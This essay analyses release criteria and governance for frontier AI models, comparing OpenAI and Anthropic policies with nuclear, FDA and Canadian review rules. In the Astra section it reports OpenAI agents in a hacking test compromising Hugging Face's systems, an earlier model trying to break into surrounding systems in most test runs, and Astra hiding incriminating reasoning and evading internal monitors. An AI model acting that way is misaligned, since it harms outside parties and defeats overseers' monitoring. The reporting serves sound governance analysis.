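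OpenAI runs automated tests with "indicative thresholds", scores it has set in advance as signs that a model may have reached a capability threshold. Its framework doesn't give the scores. The results go to an internal panel, the Safety Advisory Group, which can ask for deeper studies. A score above an indicative threshold prompts a closer look but doesn't determine the panel's finding, which also reflects "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence".

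The standard for safeguards is even looser. Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and the framework gives examples of safeguards and ways to test them, which OpenAI describes as illustrative. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post from April 2025, praised the new structure but objected that these passages generally state no level of assurance, so they commit OpenAI to little. The complaint seems fair, since a developer could require a safeguard to stop 90% of attacks or 99.9%, and either would be consistent with the text.

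### What the law requires on acceptable risk

In May 2026 OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its obligations under California's SB 53 and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Companies that sign the EU code agree to define measurable risk tiers, allow a safety margin, and proceed only if they judge the risks acceptable. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework that covers how they set and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. Neither sets a maximum level of risk for all developers.

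OpenAI's tiers still leave much to judgement. It calls its cyber tiers "measurable thresholds", but Tier 2 is defined as a model that gives small organisations "substantial capability uplift", and Tier 3 repeats the Critical definition almost word for word. The tiers for loss of control are largely exploratory, and there are none yet for harmful manipulation. OpenAI does not deploy a model if the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. It judges holistically whether the risk is acceptable, considering the scale and probability of the harm and whether the safeguards are proportionate.

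Two provisions are more useful to someone checking a decision. OpenAI must document why it found a risk acceptable, including the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. It also reports that it has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule out that they were. This default settles what happens when the evidence is unclear, as the hospital's did for incomplete records.

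Requiring developers to follow their own published frameworks may also discourage precision, because a regulator can enforce an exact limit much more easily than a promise of "appropriate" safeguards. OpenAI keeps its Preparedness Framework separate, for practices that go beyond the law, and Anthropic likewise uses other documents to address legal requirements that differ from its policy.

### The release of GPT-6 Astra

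OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity had its first real use in August 2026. A model meets the threshold if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, or if it can plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached this level. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the slowdown as required by the Preparedness Framework.

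The framework is in fact stricter. OpenAI is supposed to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. In the 2025 text, OpenAI listed security controls only for the High level and expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), dated 18 August, still described that update as forthcoming. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) linked the rewrite to models approaching or reaching the framework's critical thresholds.

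By then, some Astra training and evaluation was running under new controls while many other workloads remained paused. Whether this complied with the halt rule depends on what counts as specifying a Critical standard. If the controls that OpenAI drew up in August counted, work that met them could continue, but if the standard had to be in the framework first, all development should have stopped. The rule supports either reading, and OpenAI itself applied it.

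Part of the delay came from an earlier, separate event in which OpenAI agents running a hacking test compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI paused some frontier training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks while it secured its research systems. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer and restarted it on 28 August.

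OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, confirmed the Critical rating. Astra had scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into attacks. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 more recent flaws in V8, Google's JavaScript engine. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led trials, it also broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system. It is debatable whether this amounts to "many" critical systems, and OpenAI chose the more cautious reading.

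It released the model two days later. The table compares each step with the rules OpenAI had already published.

| Step | Did a published rule call for it? |
|---|---|
| 7 August: stricter controls because Critical "cannot be ruled out" | Largely. Models forecast to reach Critical need extra safeguards during development |
| August: some Astra work paused, some continued | Unclear. The rule was to halt until a Critical standard existed |
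| Two-week training pause | No. It was a response to the Hugging Face incident |
| 28 August: largest run restarted | No. OpenAI wrote the conditions during the pause |
| 1 September: Astra rated Critical | Yes for the definition, with judgement about the evidence |
| 3 September: release | Only in that safeguards had to "sufficiently minimize" the risk |

Most of OpenAI's evidence for the release compared Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of requests meant to trick it into giving forbidden cyber assistance, while Sol refused 59%. In a test based on the Hugging Face incident, Sol tried to break into surrounding systems in 56% of runs and Astra in none. By the rule of three, the strength of Astra's result depends on the number of runs. Doing better than Sol also doesn't justify the release by itself, because OpenAI had rated Sol only High, and the 8.5% of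 requests that get through may do more harm when the model answering them is better at hacking.

Astra did worse than Sol on one measure. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), it is less likely to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors when testers told it to try. A rule that a new model must be no worse than the previous version on any measure would have blocked the release. OpenAI weighed this result against the improvements elsewhere, added monitoring to all external use of Astra with tools, and at first limited access to its most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. These precautions are sensible, but the published framework contained no rule for weighing the results against one another. An outsider can therefore assess whether the decision was reasonable, but not whether the criteria required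 it.

Later in September, the company also used its judgement to cancel the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, after poor results in alignment tests (Jackson, 2026, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*).

### When competitors lack safeguards

Both companies' policies let them consider what other developers do by assessing marginal risk, the risk a system adds to what other available systems already pose. If a dangerous ability is already on sale elsewhere with weak protections, withholding another model that has it may prevent little harm. Anthropic adds that if careful developers pause while others continue, the least careful will set the pace of development, and the careful ones will lose the ability to do safety research on the strongest models.

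Anthropic commits to delay in two cases, both involving "highly capable" models, meaning those over the AI research threshold. In the first, Anthropic has such a model or will soon have one, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. Anthropic must then make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Until it can, it must delay for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make strong arguments that catastrophic risk is contained. It must then match or exceed their safeguards, and delay until it does.

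Suppose instead that one competitor has a highly capable model and poor safeguards. That competitor alone is enough to release Anthropic from both commitments. The first lapses because Anthropic is not alone in the lead, and the second because not all competitors have strong safeguards. A third commitment, to make a significant effort to adopt a competitor's better protections where the cost is comparable, requires no delay.

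OpenAI's clause instead lets it lower its safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must also judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase overall risk, acknowledge it publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Anyone can check whether OpenAI made a public acknowledgment, but the condition about overall risk is much harder to check. That condition matters most because, without it, every developer with such a clause could lower its safeguards to just above the weakest competitor's and still truthfully claim to be safer than that competitor.

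Applying these clauses also requires knowing what happens inside other companies, and developers disclose little about that. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies. However, if marginal risk plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, Anthropic's Risk Report must compare its models and protections with competitors', and its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report.

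### Fixed thresholds or judgement?

Supporters of fixed thresholds can point to Anthropic's early policy. The company credits it with pushing staff to develop better filters for dangerous biological and chemical requests, because they had to treat the safeguards as conditions of launch. A team that knows the requirement a year ahead can build towards it. If the requirement is whatever seems adequate just before launch, when commercial pressure is greatest, the team can hope for a lower standard. A fixed threshold also lets an auditor find a breach without being a better judge of biology or hacking than the company.

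The main argument for judgement is that the measurements are poor. OpenAI's public hacking test was no longer informative by the time it mattered, and a rule tied to it would have based the decision on a score the model might have achieved by remembering the answers. Judgement can also be stricter than the rules. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the general public although its policy did not require it to.

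Fixed thresholds also give a company a reason to deny that a model has crossed one. If crossing the threshold stops all work on a product worth billions, the people interpreting an ambiguous result have an interest in finding that the model falls just short. A graded response makes the danger easier to admit. OpenAI's handling of Astra partly fits this argument. The company announced a possible Critical rating the morning after reaching that conclusion, and its reading of the halt rule allowed some work to continue. This case doesn't show what OpenAI would have done if the announcement had meant stopping all work.

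The same interest can also distort judgement, which is harder to detect than a misreported score. A colleague can show that a reported score is false, but someone who weighs the totality of the evidence generously has only expressed an opinion. Removing the threshold therefore doesn't remove the incentive. Treating a model as over the line whenever the company can't rule that out does more to counter that incentive, because the company then no longer benefits from ambiguous evidence.

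The two approaches are more compatible than the dispute suggests. A developer could leave its choice of tests open until late in development, then record the tests and passing scores before anyone runs them, as OpenAI's researchers did when they forecast the behaviour of GPT-5.4. To depart from the result, the Safety Advisory Group or its equivalent would have to explain why in writing. The policy would stay flexible about new dangers, and an auditor could still see which decisions went against the agreed test.

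Some rules avoid the measurement problem, such as Anthropic's 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model for research on making models more capable. Once the company has defined which models count, when the clock starts and which work is capabilities research, an employee with access to the usage logs can check whether it kept to the rule, without expertise in evaluating models. But the rule concerns only time, so an alarming test result on the third day would not extend the wait unless another criterion specified which results do.

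## What should a review board be allowed to decide?

Somebody has to apply a release criterion, however precise it is. Suppose the hospital's discharge assistant fails its test, with four serious omissions in 600 summaries, and the medical director wants to use it anyway because the wards are short of doctors. The review board's remit should state whether the director may do that, whether the vendor's next update has to come back to the board, and whether the board could have refused the assistant for a reason nobody had raised before.

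A review board's remit needs to specify which systems and changes the board reviews and who decides whether a case is in scope. It also needs to specify which outcomes the board may impose and on what grounds, when it must decide, and what happens if it doesn't. Most of these problems are older than AI, and regulators of medical research, nuclear plants and medical devices have written down answers to several of them.

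### Which systems and changes trigger a review

Canada's federal directive on automated decision-making applies to systems based on their effect on people. It covers those that make or support an administrative decision, meaning one that could affect somebody's legal rights, privileges or interests. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* includes a tool that summarises an applicant's file for the officer deciding on a benefit, but not one that summarises a news article for colleagues, even though the same language model could do both jobs. A system is still in scope when a person makes the final decision, and so is a pilot if it affects real clients.

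Changes to an existing system are harder to define. Under the guide, a department must check compliance again if it upgrades a system's analytical abilities, applies it to a different population or uses it for another service. It doesn't have to check again after security patches, routine maintenance or retraining that doesn't "significantly" affect how the system functions. The department therefore has to judge whether the effect of retraining is significant, which is the most difficult case.

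Nuclear operators in the United States work from a more exact list. The eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments* gives the text of the rule, 10 CFR 50.59, as it stood on 9 July 2026. An operator may change the plant or the procedures described in its safety report without prior approval only if the change requires no amendment to the technical specifications in its licence and the answer to all eight of these questions is no. Would the change:

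- make an accident that the safety report already covers more than minimally more frequent;
- make a malfunction of safety equipment more than minimally more likely;
- make the consequences of such an accident more than minimally worse;
- make the consequences of such a malfunction more than minimally worse;
- make a new type of accident possible;
- make possible a malfunction of safety equipment with a new kind of result;
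- exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that holds in radioactive material;
- depart from the method of evaluation behind the safety analysis?

According to the Federal Register (1998), the earlier test was whether a change involved an "unreviewed safety question". *Plans for Final Rule* (Travers, 1999) presented a revision by the regulator's staff to clarify when operators had to evaluate a change and when they needed approval. Two engineers could still disagree about an answer, because "more than minimally" is not a number. But they have to consider each route to harm separately, and they compare the change with a written description of the plant instead of a general sense of how safe it is.

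A nuclear operator that changes an element of its evaluation method needs approval unless the results are conservative or essentially the same as before. Asking whether the evaluation method has changed would also be useful for AI, because a team can make a system look safer without changing it by switching to an easier test or a more lenient grader.

### Agreeing on changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of AI medical devices get planned changes authorised in advance. Under a provision of the U.S. Code from December 2022, a company can submit a "predetermined change control plan" with its device. If the FDA authorises the plan, later changes that follow it need no new submission. The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that the plan describe the changes, the methods for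 developing, testing and introducing them, and their likely effects. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) point out in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that the guidance also explains when a change still needs a new submission.

Suppose a company sells software that looks for tumours in chest scans and intends to retrain it twice a year on new images. Its plan would set the tests and passing scores beforehand. If a retrained version misses a score, the company can keep selling the old one. Releasing the new version anyway would depart from the plan. According to the previous edition of the guidance, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), that departure would generally make the device "adulterated and misbranded", and the agency could go to court to stop sales.

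The law also guards against gradual decline. Many companies get a device cleared by showing that it is substantially equivalent to an existing one. If the existing device has a change plan, the company must compare the new device with the version the FDA cleared, before any changes under the plan. This prevents a company from using a series of slightly worse updates to lower the standard for its next product, which a simple "no worse than the previous version" criterion would allow.

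An AI developer's review board could authorise routine retraining in the same way. The approach suits changes that people can foresee and test. It would be much less useful for a model like Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic held back for extra checks because its abilities seemed to have jumped.

### Who decides whether a case is in scope

Often the team that wants the system also decides how much review it needs. In Canada, the department completes the government's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a questionnaire. The May 2026 version has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 77. If the department gets at least 80% of the mitigation points, it deducts 15% from the risk score. The resulting score, as a percentage of the maximum risk score, determines the system's impact level.

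The level then determines the department's duties. In the table, the number of experts comes from the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, and the approvals from the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*.

| Impact level | Share of maximum score | Outside experts who review the system | Who had to approve its operation (2023) |
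|---|---|---|---|
| I, little or none | 0–25% | None | Nobody |
| II, moderate | 26–50% | At least one | Nobody |
| III, high | 51–75% | At least one | Deputy head, the official who runs the department |
| IV, very high | 76–100% | At least two | Treasury Board, a cabinet committee |

The Government of Canada's 2024 consultation draft, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, proposed adding approval by an assistant deputy minister at the two lower levels. The government updated the directive on 24 June 2025, according to its *Progress on AI in government*.

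A score makes the classification easy to check, but a small difference in the answers can change the result. A system with 90 risk points, or 53% of the maximum, is at level III. If the department has 61 mitigation points, it is just short of the 80% needed to lower the risk score, and the system stays at level III. With 62, the score falls to 76.5 points, or 45%, and the system drops to level II. Under the 2023 rules, that one point would have decided whether the head of the department had to approve the system.

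A more serious weakness is how the assessment handles missing information. Under the instructions, a department that doesn't know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious on mitigation questions, but on risk questions it scores an unknown risk as a low one. Questions about data alone carry up to 55 of the 169 risk points, and a department that buys a system may know little about the vendor's data. Expert reviewers are supposed to check the answers first, but a system at level I gets no expert review, so people outside the project may not notice that unknown answers put it at that level.

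Nuclear operators also classify their own changes, but they must write down why a change needed no approval, keep the records of plant changes until the licence ends, and send the regulator a summary at least every 24 months. A review board could ask teams for a similar list of everything they judged out of scope, though it would need the list far more often. The board should also be able to review any case on the list, because otherwise a team could avoid review by deciding that it doesn't need one.

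### Advisory and binding boards

An advisory board gives an opinion and somebody else decides. Canada's expert reviewers, for example, write a report that separates major from minor issues, and the department responds with corrections or with reasons for rejecting the recommendations. The assistant deputy minister responsible for the programme considers both documents before launch.

This arrangement leaves responsibility with the official who runs the service and will have to answer for it, but the reviewers can't stop a system from being deployed. The department chooses them, and the official who receives their advice runs the programme that wants the system. Their influence comes mainly from publication, because the department must publish the review before the system goes into use. It may publish a plain-language summary instead where security, privacy or intellectual property limits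 disclosure. The guide encourages the department to publish its response but doesn't require it, so a department could reject a warning without telling the public why.

A binding board's refusal stops the proposal. The best-known examples are the institutional review boards that examine research on people in the United States. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Review by Institution*, 45 CFR 46.112, university or hospital officials may reject a study the board has approved, but they may not approve one it hasn't. The FDA's own research rules set the same limit, according to the eCFR's *Review by institution* as of June 2026.

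Under a one-directional override, the people above the board can add a refusal but can't remove one. This suits organisations whose leaders have more to gain from approval than the board does. The leaders can still stop a study for reasons outside the board's expertise, such as cost, so the board doesn't have to consider those reasons itself.

The rule also has drawbacks. If the board refuses because it misread a test, the head of the institution can't correct the mistake, so the team needs a way to get the board, or another body with the same authority, to reconsider. Leaders may still be able to influence the board through appointments and budgets. The rule also assumes that doing nothing is the safer choice, which is usually reasonable for a new experiment on volunteers but less so when a refusal keeps a worse assistant in use.

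An organisation could make the board's refusals binding for systems whose failure might be severe or irreversible, and advisory for other systems. The remit should state whether refusals are binding, and for which systems, so that people don't treat a binding refusal as advisory just because it is inconvenient. It should also list the decisions the board can make and say whether these include imposing conditions or withdrawing an earlier approval.

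### Grounds for refusal

A board that has no grounds for refusal can't be responsible for an approval, because it had no power to do anything else. Outsiders have just as much trouble holding a board to account if it can refuse on any grounds. Suppose it refuses to let a coding agent change the company's payment software because "the timing is wrong". Nobody can show that timing was outside its authority, or that it broke a rule by approving a similar agent a month earlier, since it was free to consider timing or ignore it.

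If the grounds for the board's decisions are listed, a team can have an unlisted ground struck out of a refusal, and an auditor can object to an approval if the board never considered a listed ground, such as reliability.

Release criteria may omit a danger that nobody foresaw. US medical device law has a useful model for handling this. For devices that qualify for faster development and review, the FDA and the maker can agree in writing on clinical protocols that bind them both. Under the U.S. Code, the agency can depart from an agreed protocol without the maker's consent only if the director of the reviewing office decides that there is a substantial scientific issue essential to judging safety or effectiveness. The director must put the decision in writing, and must first offer the maker a meeting and document the issue there.

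A review board could have a reserve ground of the same kind, for serious harm that its criteria don't cover. To use it, the chair would have to describe the harm, give the evidence and sign the finding. The board would then propose a new criterion, so that the next team knows about the problem in advance. If half the board's refusals relied on the reserve ground, that would suggest that the ordinary criteria were inadequate or that the board was ignoring them.

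### Deadlines and silence

Without a deadline, a board can in effect refuse a system by never reviewing it. Canada's guide to expert review suggests allowing one to three months in the project plan, but that estimate doesn't determine what happens if the review takes longer.

If silence counts as approval, the board has a strong reason to act, but a team may get a dangerous system through by submitting it when the board is busiest. Treating silence as refusal protects people from the system during the delay but leaves the team waiting. Both US regimes take the more cautious approach. A research study can't go ahead until the ethics board approves it, whatever the cause of the delay. The FDA accepts change plans only in types of submission on which it makes an affirmative decision.

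For low-risk systems, it seems acceptable to treat ten working days without a response from the board as approval, as long as the board can reopen the case. For high-risk systems, silence should never count as approval. If the board misses the deadline, the case could go to a named executive, who can find substitute reviewers, set a final date and record that the board was late. Under a one-directional override, the executive can't approve the system. The remit should also specify when the review period starts. A sensible rule is that the board has a few days to list all the missing evidence, and can't later pause the review period for something it could have asked for then.

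### Waivers

A waiver is recorded permission to deploy a system that does not meet a named criterion. Unlike an override, it leaves the board's finding in place. The hospital accepts that the assistant failed and allows limited use anyway.

For the assistant with four omissions, a waiver might allow two wards to use it for 60 days while the vendor works on a fix, with a doctor checking every draft against the patient's record. The waiver would state the failed criterion, the test result, the reason for the exception and the extra protections. One named person would sign it, because when a committee signs, each member can easily assume that the others have checked. After 60 days, the wards would have to stop using the assistant unless a new version had passed.

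A waiver should have an expiry date because an open-ended one in effect replaces the criterion. Repeated renewals can do the same, so each renewal should require new evidence and sign-off from someone more senior. If several teams need the same waiver, the criterion may be wrong, and the organisation should change it openly. The organisation can also write predictable exceptions into the criterion from the start, as Google's example policy does by allowing security fixes during a freeze on other changes.

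Canadian departments can formally request an exception to the directive by identifying the requirement they can't meet and explaining why. The project's assistant deputy minister and the department's chief information officer must both approve the request before it goes to a government-wide review board for a decision. The guide to the directive's scope doesn't call for exceptions to have an expiry date.

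The board's authority also depends on who can sign waivers. If the medical director can waive any criterion alone, the director can undo the board's refusal by signing a waiver. To keep the override one-directional, the remit has to require the board's agreement to every waiver, at least for criteria that protect against severe harm.

### Delegation and the Boeing 737 MAX

Boards with too many cases may let the applicant's own staff make some of the findings. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long done this with aircraft manufacturers, whose engineers know the designs and far outnumber the agency's. At Boeing, selected employees acted as the FAA's representatives while the company paid them.

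Boeing certified the 737 MAX as a new version of an existing aircraft, so the review concentrated on what had changed. One addition was MCAS, software that could push the nose down by moving the horizontal tail. Boeing first limited each movement to 0.6 degrees, then raised the limit to 2.5 degrees so MCAS would also work at low speeds. In the version that went into service, a faulty reading from a single sensor could trigger MCAS repeatedly. This contributed to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people.

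In its September 2020 final report on the aircraft, the US House transportation committee described a 2012 simulator session in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation and considered the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed a response within four seconds. Some of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the session, and the committee found no evidence that they had told the agency. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who answered said they perceived undue pressure. FAA managers had also sided with Boeing against the agency's own specialists on other safety questions, the kind of override that the research ethics rule prohibits.

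The nuclear rule's questions might have caught the change to MCAS. The change let the software move the tail four times as far, which looks like more than a minimal increase in the consequences of a malfunction. But Boeing's engineers would have answered the questions, and they could have answered no if they had assumed that pilots would react in time. Even good questions don't make delegation safe when the people answering them depend on the applicant and the regulator doesn't check their assumptions.

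Congress changed the system in December 2020. The FAA must now approve the people a manufacturer selects, and the law protects them from interference by their managers. The FAA must also review the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will behave before it delegates certain findings on critical design features.

Many AI teams decide for themselves whether an update is routine, which is delegation in practice. A board can reasonably leave small, reversible changes to these teams and inspect a random sample. It should keep the decision on changes that give a system more power to act, such as letting a coding agent make changes that it could previously only suggest. The people making delegated findings also need to be able to report directly to the board, without going through the manager whose launch depends on those findings.

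### Narrow or broad remits?

Narrow remits can leave some harms that no board covers. In the hospital, a security board might check who can read the patient data while a clinical board counts omissions. Neither would ask whether the summaries had become so long that family doctors no longer read them. The review of the 737 MAX had a similar gap. An international panel of aviation regulators reported in October 2019 that the certification documents submitted to the FAA had not evaluated MCAS as a complete and integrated function.

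The case against broad remits is that they let board members refuse whatever they dislike. Teams can't prepare for criteria they haven't seen, so they may try to please influential members instead. Similar systems can get different decisions, and a useful system may never be deployed because one person was uneasy about it.

Unreviewed harms seem the more serious problem where the damage could be severe, because the people affected usually have no part in the review, while a refused team can complain. But a broad remit only permits a board to look at everything, and doesn't ensure that anyone looks at the length of the summaries. It would help more to give one person the job of finding the harms that no board covers and assigning each to a board.

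A board can also have broader power to investigate than to refuse. It could raise any concern in writing and refer it to whoever has authority over it, but refuse only on its listed grounds or the reserve ground. For a serious concern outside its remit, it could impose a hold of, say, 14 days while the other body decides. A mistaken concern might then delay a team by two weeks, which is acceptable if such holds are rare and the board has to record each one.

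## Who makes the final decision in frontier AI companies?

At most leading AI companies, the specialists who assess a model's dangers only advise, and executives decide whether to release it. Executives can release a model over the specialists' objections, whereas a university's leaders cannot approve a study that an ethics board has rejected. The companies differ in who else has to agree to a release, and in whether anyone above the executives can stop it before it happens.

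The table shows the usual route for a potentially dangerous model at Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic's route follows version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI's combines its 2025 Preparedness Framework with its agreements with two state attorneys general.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who recommends | Internal experts draft a Risk Report, and other internal reviewers criticise it | The Safety Advisory Group |
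| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The chief executive or a person the chief executive designates |
| Who can overrule them | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which must both approve the report if marginal risk plays a major role | The board can reverse a decision, and its Safety and Security Committee can halt a release |
| Who hears about it | The board and the Trust, after the decision, and staff with regular security clearance | The Safety and Security Committee, and employees who ask for a summary |

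### Anthropic's two decision-makers

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is the staff member in charge of carrying out the company's policy. The officer and the chief executive together make what Anthropic calls the "ultimate determination" on whether a risk assessment is adequate and what the company does next. They must then promptly send their decision, the Risk Report and the internal reviewers' comments to the board and the Trust. The board can object at that point and, like any board, could eventually replace the chief executive, but the model may already be in use.

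The order changes when marginal risk "plays a major role" in a decision to go ahead. Suppose Anthropic concludes that a model would help attackers considerably, but that three competitors already sell models that help them just as much. The board and the Trust must then explicitly approve the Risk Report. An extra check is sensible here because a company can easily accept the argument that "others are doing it anyway" when judging its own product.

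But the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the judgement calls on how to interpret the policy, and so has a large say in whether the argument counts as having played a major role and the decision goes to the board for approval. The board and the Trust also approve reports rather than releases, and Anthropic may deploy a model between reports. If it deploys a significantly riskier model internally during that time, the next report has to explain how it made the decision and whether the decision still looks reasonable.

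The officer also approves decisions about individual models, receives reports of possible breaches and can propose policy changes, which the board must approve. This gives outsiders one obvious person to question, but the same person both interprets and applies the rules. Version 3.0 has no procedure for resolving disagreements between the officer and the chief executive. If both must approve, the officer has a veto. The strength of that veto depends on whether the chief executive can replace the officer, which the policy doesn't specify.

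### OpenAI's advisory group

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group consists of leaders from different parts of the company. It reviews the test results, judges whether a model has crossed a capability threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough, and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone they designate, appoints the members for one-year terms and chooses the chair, who makes any final decision on the group's behalf.

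OpenAI states that its leadership can also decide without the group's participation, so that the group cannot "filibuster". This keeps the group from blocking a proposal by never reviewing it. However, the clause isn't limited to cases where the group is late, so the leadership could also approve a model before the group has met. OpenAI promises to document the group's decisions and reasoning, and employees may request a summary, with limits for highly sensitive information. So an employee could probably find out that the leadership had gone against the group's advice, but OpenAI doesn't promise to tell the public.

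The group does have the final say on one matter. If it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, the group decides.

OpenAI's newer *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with the law, assigns responsibility to companies instead of people. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for compliance in California, and OpenAI Ireland Limited is responsible in the European Union, where the Irish company's directors oversee the risks. OpenAI refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for details of how deployment decisions work.

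### The agreements with two attorneys general

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and a nonprofit still controls the business. When the business became a public benefit corporation in October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained 20 concessions in return for letting the change proceed. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by advocacy groups critical of the restructuring, reviewed OpenAI's compliance in September 2026.

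Several of the concessions affect release decisions. On safety and security matters, the corporation's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits humanity, not shareholders' financial interests. The nonprofit board's Safety and Security Committee can require measures to reduce risk, including halting a release. Its chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the nonprofit's board but can observe the corporation's board meetings.

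The committee has used its authority. Kolter testified in May 2026, during Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that it had twice "formally requested" delays to models. Its requests for more data had also delayed other models, and Kolter reported no pushback. His testimony is better evidence of a working check than a policy clause, but it leaves out which models the committee delayed, for how long and why. It also doesn't show what would have happened if OpenAI had refused, because OpenAI complied with the requests.

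The campaign mainly doubts that the committee can find out enough to intervene. The committee's members are part-time directors, and there is no public sign that they have their own staff. Nine of the nonprofit's ten directors also sit on the corporation's board. The agreements required a second director who serves only the nonprofit by late October 2026, and OpenAI had not named one by September. OpenAI has not published the contract that gives the committee its approval rights, or explained what counts as a safety and security decision, so outsiders can't tell whether, for example, restarting a paused training run needs the committee's consent.

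Not For Private Gain rates OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" on several concessions. The ratings come from advocates who relied on public information and concede that much of the relevant information is private. Their factual points about the overlapping boards and the unpublished contract are more useful than the ratings.

### Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta

On paper, Google DeepMind gave its internal councils more authority than OpenAI gave its advisory group. Under the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, a model that had reached a capability threshold could go on general release only after an "appropriate corporate governance body" found its safety case adequate. The examples included an AGI Safety Council and a Responsibility and Safety Council. In September 2025, the company extended these reviews to some large-scale internal deployments. However, readers could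 not tell which council would hear a particular case, who sat on it, or whether Google's chief executive could overrule it.

Microsoft's February 2025 Frontier Governance Framework gave the final decision to the executive officers responsible for AI governance, or their delegates. They received a recommendation, with arguments that the safeguards had reduced the risk enough and that the benefits outweighed the remaining risk. Meta's framework from the same month referred to review by "senior-level decision-makers". Both companies review products separately, and those reviews may involve other people.

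These descriptions are too general to settle a dispute about who has authority. If a Microsoft delegate approves a model, an auditor needs to know who delegated the decision and whether the delegation covered that kind of model.

### The Deployment Safety Board

Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review powerful new models before release. In June 2024, the New York Times reported an allegation by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India in 2022 without the board's approval. Microsoft at first denied that the tests had used any OpenAI model. It later acknowledged that some had included an early version of GPT-4, which the board had not reviewed beforehand.

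A company can easily regard a small test with real customers as preparation for a release. Canada's directive on automated decisions avoids this problem by covering any pilot that affects real clients. A joint board also needs a rule about which company must notify it, because otherwise each company can assume the other has.

Another dispute concerned a model that OpenAI itself planned to release. In recorded testimony shown in court in May 2026, former OpenAI chief technology officer Mira Murati said that chief executive Sam Altman had wrongly told her a new model did not need to go through the Deployment Safety Board. An extract from Keach Hagey's biography of Altman, published in the Wall Street Journal in March 2025, had described what appears to be the same episode. According to Hagey, Altman said GPT-4 Turbo's exemption came from the company's lawyers, but its top lawyer told Murati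 that he had not said the model was exempt.

Murati's testimony doesn't establish whether Altman misled her or misunderstood the lawyers. Either way, she had to find out by asking around. If an exemption had required the board's written approval, she could have asked to see the document. OpenAI's present framework comes closer to such a rule because the Safety Advisory Group decides unclear questions of scope, but a question reaches the group only if someone admits that the scope is unclear.

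### The risk assessment for Bard

In April 2023, shortly after Google launched its chatbot Bard, The New York Times reported that two reviewers in the company's responsible innovation group had recommended against the launch because they thought the chatbot made inaccurate and dangerous statements. According to the newspaper's sources, the group's director, Jen Gennai, removed the recommendation from their assessment and played down the risks.

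Gennai replied that Bard was an experiment, so the reviewers weren't supposed to give an opinion on whether to proceed. She said she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added more risks to the document. Google said it had released Bard as a limited experiment because of these internal debates.

The two accounts conflict over how the edits changed the description of the risks, and only the drafts could settle that. They also conflict over whether reviewers of an experiment could recommend against launch. If Google's rules allowed it, Gennai had no good reason to remove the recommendation. If not, the reviewers overstepped their role, though the people deciding on the launch would surely still have wanted to know what they thought.

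A rule against editing reviewers' findings would have helped in either case. A director who disagrees with a finding could attach a signed comment, and whoever makes the decision would read both. This would let the director correct mistakes and let an auditor see later who changed the advice and why.

### What happened to OpenAI's Preparedness team?

OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks. The original Preparedness Framework made the team responsible for research, evaluations, monitoring and forecasting, and for regular reports to the Safety Advisory Group.

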